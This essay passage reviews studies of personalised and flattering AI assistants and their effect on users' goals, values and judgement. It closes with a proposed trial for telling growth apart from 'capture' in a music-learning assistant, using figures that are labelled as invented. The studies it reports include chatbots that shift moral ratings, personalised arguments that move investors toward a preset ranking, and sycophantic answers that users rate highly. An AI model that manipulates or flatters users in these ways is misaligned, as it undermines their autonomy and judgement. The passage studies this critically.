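Personalisation didn't always make models more compliant. In separate tests on nine models, Kelley and Riedl compared answers written with and without a user profile. When users asked for personal advice, the personalised answer accepted their framing more readily in only 27% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. In debates, the personalised answer was more open to the user's opinion in 70% of comparisons.

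The users in GoalPref-Bench are simulated, and only one model played the assistant. The bigger problem for aspirations is that each user's goal stays the same. If the student says in week six that she would rather join a choir than finish her Bach course, a judge following the benchmark's rules would probably fail the assistant for agreeing with her, even if she has just discovered what attracted her to music. The benchmark is better suited to cases like Alice's diet, where someone has asked the assistant to hold them to a decision.

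*Long-term Measurements* makes a similar criticism of conversational tests in general and adds that what people's statements mean can depend on how much time passes. Ten mentions of low mood in one conversation may reflect curiosity about the subject, whereas one mention a week for ten weeks may indicate a serious problem. A test that measures time by the amount of text can't distinguish these cases. The paper recommends treating the model as an intervention and measuring its effects on people.

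### Experiments on people's plans and judgements

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, asked 14 people to plan a long-term task with ChatGPT and interviewed them as they worked. Their topics included weight loss, filmmaking and, for one 81-year-old, learning more about how the world works. Participants liked having a large goal divided into small steps, and several found the chatbot encouraging. One said it would be more believable "if it didn't compliment people so much". Wang and Liu concluded that the chatbot's focus on success sometimes hid the possibility of failure and made people overconfident about their plans.

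This conclusion rests on interviews. The researchers didn't observe whether anyone carried out a plan, so they couldn't compare what people expected with what happened. A later study could make that comparison by asking people how likely they are to still be practising in six months, then checking how many are. If the average forecast is 80% and only 40% are still practising, people were overconfident by 40 percentage points.

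*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested whether personalising AI advice makes it more influential. In the study, 240 investors ranked three drug companies' shares, discussed them with an AI system and then ranked them again. The researchers had chosen the AI's ranking in advance, without regard to the participant's. For half the participants, the AI related its arguments to details such as their job, income and values.

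Of those who received this kind of personalisation, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and their odds of moving further toward the AI's ranking were about twice as high. They noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced, but didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. A satisfaction survey would therefore not have detected the influence, and noticing the personalisation didn't prevent it. Matching the AI's style to a participant's personality had no reliable effect on rankings.

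Ranking shares is very different from learning to love music, and the experiment measured only the immediate effect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also measured the effect two weeks later. Its 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to make them stricter about acts they had rated below 5 and more lenient about those they had rated above 5. The average low rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later, while the average high rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot barely changed.

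Extreme answers also tend to move toward the middle when people answer again, which is the direction the chatbot was pushing. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out as the explanation. They also infer that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since a person can notice an attempt to persuade them without finding it especially convincing.

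Two studies of goal-setting deal more directly with aspirations. In the first, *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), 470 people reflected on their past year. Some then wrote three goals, while others received goals that a language model had written from their reflections. The model's goals were more specific, more measurable and better formed in other ways, but they felt less like the person's own, especially to people with little confidence in their abilities. Two weeks later, 46.6% of those with AI-written goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 72.8% of those who wrote their own.

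Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults to an AI career coach, a written questionnaire on similar topics, or no support. Among the 323 people in the final analysis, average progress after two weeks on a seven-point scale was 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. The coach did significantly better than no support but not significantly better than the questionnaire. It made people feel more accountable, but their goals didn't fit their interests and values any better. Without the questionnaire group, the conversation would have seemed responsible for gains that a list of questions might have produced.

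### Months of use and millions of conversations

Longer studies mostly measure well-being and dependence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for people who dropped out, but they didn't assign anyone to use the service, so other differences between users could still explain part of the result.

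*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their average score for dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20, while their motivation weakened, as did both their positive and negative attitudes toward AI. It isn't clear how well such scores capture dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing scales didn't match young adults' own reports, and suggests that frequency of use and changes in behaviour may be more informative than session length.

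Randomised studies of repeated use can separate the AI's effect from differences between the people who choose it, though they tend to be shorter. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people talked to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, while a fourth group used none. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that AI designed to seek a relationship improved people's mood during conversations but not their longer-term well-being. Similarly, an assistant may make every guided evening pleasant without increasing the student's love of music.

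Taking the AI away can reveal effects that are hidden while people have it. In a reading task in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked with or without AI help, and then all answered three questions alone. Those who had started with AI help solved 76% of these questions, compared with 89% for the others. They also skipped more questions.

*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of real conversations, measured risks to people's judgement. It used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, and found severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality in 0.076% of them. Milder problems were much more common in some areas, such as relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% of conversations showed at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions.

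The study found no confirmed distortion of anyone's value judgements, but it could confirm one only if the person recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. It also didn't link conversations by the same user, so it couldn't show whether anyone's values changed over time, for example whether a student gradually came to share her assistant's taste.

### A trial with two sets of standards

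We could combine the strengths of these studies in a trial with 600 adults who want to learn to love classical music. The researchers would randomly divide them into three groups of 200. One group gets the assistant for six months, another gets a printed course with the same recordings, and the last gets nothing until the trial is over. The trial would run as follows:

1. Before anyone knows their group, each person writes down what they hope will change, what would count as a good or bad outcome, which kinds of persuasion they would object to, and when it would be sensible to give up. They answer again a week later, so that the researchers can see how much the answers vary by chance.
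2. The researchers lock these answers away. The assistant never sees them and can't steer people toward satisfying their wording.
3. After six months, everyone loses access to the assistant.
4. Three months later, each person writes new standards without rereading the old ones. The researchers also collect listening diaries, spending records and the results of a test in which people try to tell two performances apart.
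5. Assessors who don't know anyone's group judge this evidence twice, once by the person's earlier standards and once by the later ones.

The assessors apply the earlier standards because the person might now read her old words differently. They can't judge how much she enjoys the music, so they would have to rely on her diary. Collecting different kinds of evidence is also important because they can disagree. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people using an exercise chatbot reported taking more steps over the weeks, but their intentions and confidence hardly changed.

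| | Good by her later standards | Bad by her later standards |
|---|---|---|
| **Good by her earlier standards** | Strong evidence that she is better off | She got what she asked for and no longer wants it |
| **Bad by her earlier standards** | Either growth or capture | Evidence that the attempt failed or did harm |

Someone who gives up can still have a good outcome. If the student wrote that she would stop if she still felt nothing after twenty concerts, and then did so, she has carried out her plan sensibly.

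The hardest cases are those in which a person approves of the outcome by her later standards but not by her earlier ones. A student who hoped to enjoy symphonies may have fallen in love with the viola and stopped listening to them. Another may have written that she didn't want music to replace her friends, but now spends every evening alone with her assistant's playlists and says she is happy. To distinguish these cases, the assessors could ask each student what was wrong with her earlier standard. The viola player can say that she hadn't yet heard much chamber music. If the other student can only say that she no longer cares about her friends, that is more worrying, although some people have good reasons for leaving old friends behind.

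### Interpreting a 15-point difference

Suppose that after six months, 40% of the people with the assistant (80 people) are still pursuing the aspiration, compared with 25% (50 people) of those who got nothing. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 6 to 24 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Access to the assistant changed what people did, and if their continued pursuit reflects what they want, it also influenced their preferences relative to having no assistant. If 38% of the people given the printed course also continued, most of the difference probably came from the recordings.

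The 15-point difference doesn't show that anyone benefited. A betting app could produce the same figures, and some of the people who kept going might have been better off stopping. The difference is also a net figure. The assistant might have kept 15 people in every hundred going who would otherwise have stopped, or it might have kept 25 going and caused 10 others to stop.

The next table adds further invented results for two versions of the trial. Both have the same 15-point difference.

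| Share of the whole group | No assistant | Assistant, if people grew | Assistant, if it captured them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still pursuing music at six months | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Still pursuing it three months after access ended | 22% | 36% | 21% |
| Could tell the two performances apart | 20% | 35% | 21% |
| Good outcome by earlier standards | 30% | 44% | 21% |
| Good outcome by later standards | 31% | 46% | 47% |

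The later standards favour the assistant about equally in both versions, which is the weakness of reflective endorsement again. The other results differ between the versions. People who grew kept going without the assistant, heard more in the music and did better by the standards they had written in advance.

None of these results is decisive alone. People also give up after losing a good human teacher, so a drop after access ends is most worrying if it is larger than the drop after ordinary lessons end. Earlier standards can be naive, as the viola player's were. But if people with the assistant do worse than the others on all three measures and still approve of the outcome more, capture is the better explanation.

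The percentages have to cover everyone in each group. The 80 people still pursuing music with the assistant probably include some who would have given up without it, so comparing only them with the 50 still pursuing it in the other group would compare different kinds of people. Leaving out people who stop replying causes a similar problem. If only 120 of the 200 people with the assistant reply and 48 of them are still pursuing music, that is 40% of those who replied but could be as little as 24% of the group.

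The researchers could also use the arbitrary recommendation from Rahman and colleagues, tossing a coin to decide whether the assistant introduces each person to string music or choral music first. If 55% of people end up preferring the kind they heard first, the assistant has mostly left the choice to them, but if 90% do, the order has largely determined their preference. It would help to compare this with the figure for human teachers, who also pass on their enthusiasms.

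Even this trial would be short for an aspiration that takes years, and by the time it ended, the developers would probably have replaced the model. It would also give only average effects, which wouldn't show whether the assistant had helped this student. She could get some idea by writing down her standards at the start and sealing them, taking a month off from the assistant now and then, and later reading the standards with a friend.

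### Warning signs

Designers can't run a nine-month trial for every update, but they can watch for signs of trouble in between.

Goals can drift toward whatever is easy to track. In the career-coaching trial, people who used the coach set goals that scored 2.04 out of 4 for having deadlines and measurable results, compared with 0.85 for the questionnaire group and 0.75 for people with no support. Such goals may be useful at work, but for the music student they could lead to the value collapse that Nguyen describes. Every few months, someone who hasn't seen her progress reports could compare her current goals with her original statement and count how many still serve it.

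An assistant can also make its users more alike, which no single user can notice. Suppose people without the assistant divide equally among four favourite kinds of music. Two people picked at random then have a 25% chance of sharing a favourite. If 70% of the assistant's users prefer one kind and 10% prefer each of the others, the chance is 52%. The designer should compare users with non-users over the same period, because a popular film, for example, could temporarily draw both groups to the same kind of music.

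The most serious warning sign is approval rising while people fail to meet the standards they recorded in advance. *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. If approval climbs for several months while fewer people meet their earlier standards, the designer should stop using approval to train the assistant until someone other than the assistant has interviewed a sample of users. Some will have outgrown their standards and be able to explain why.
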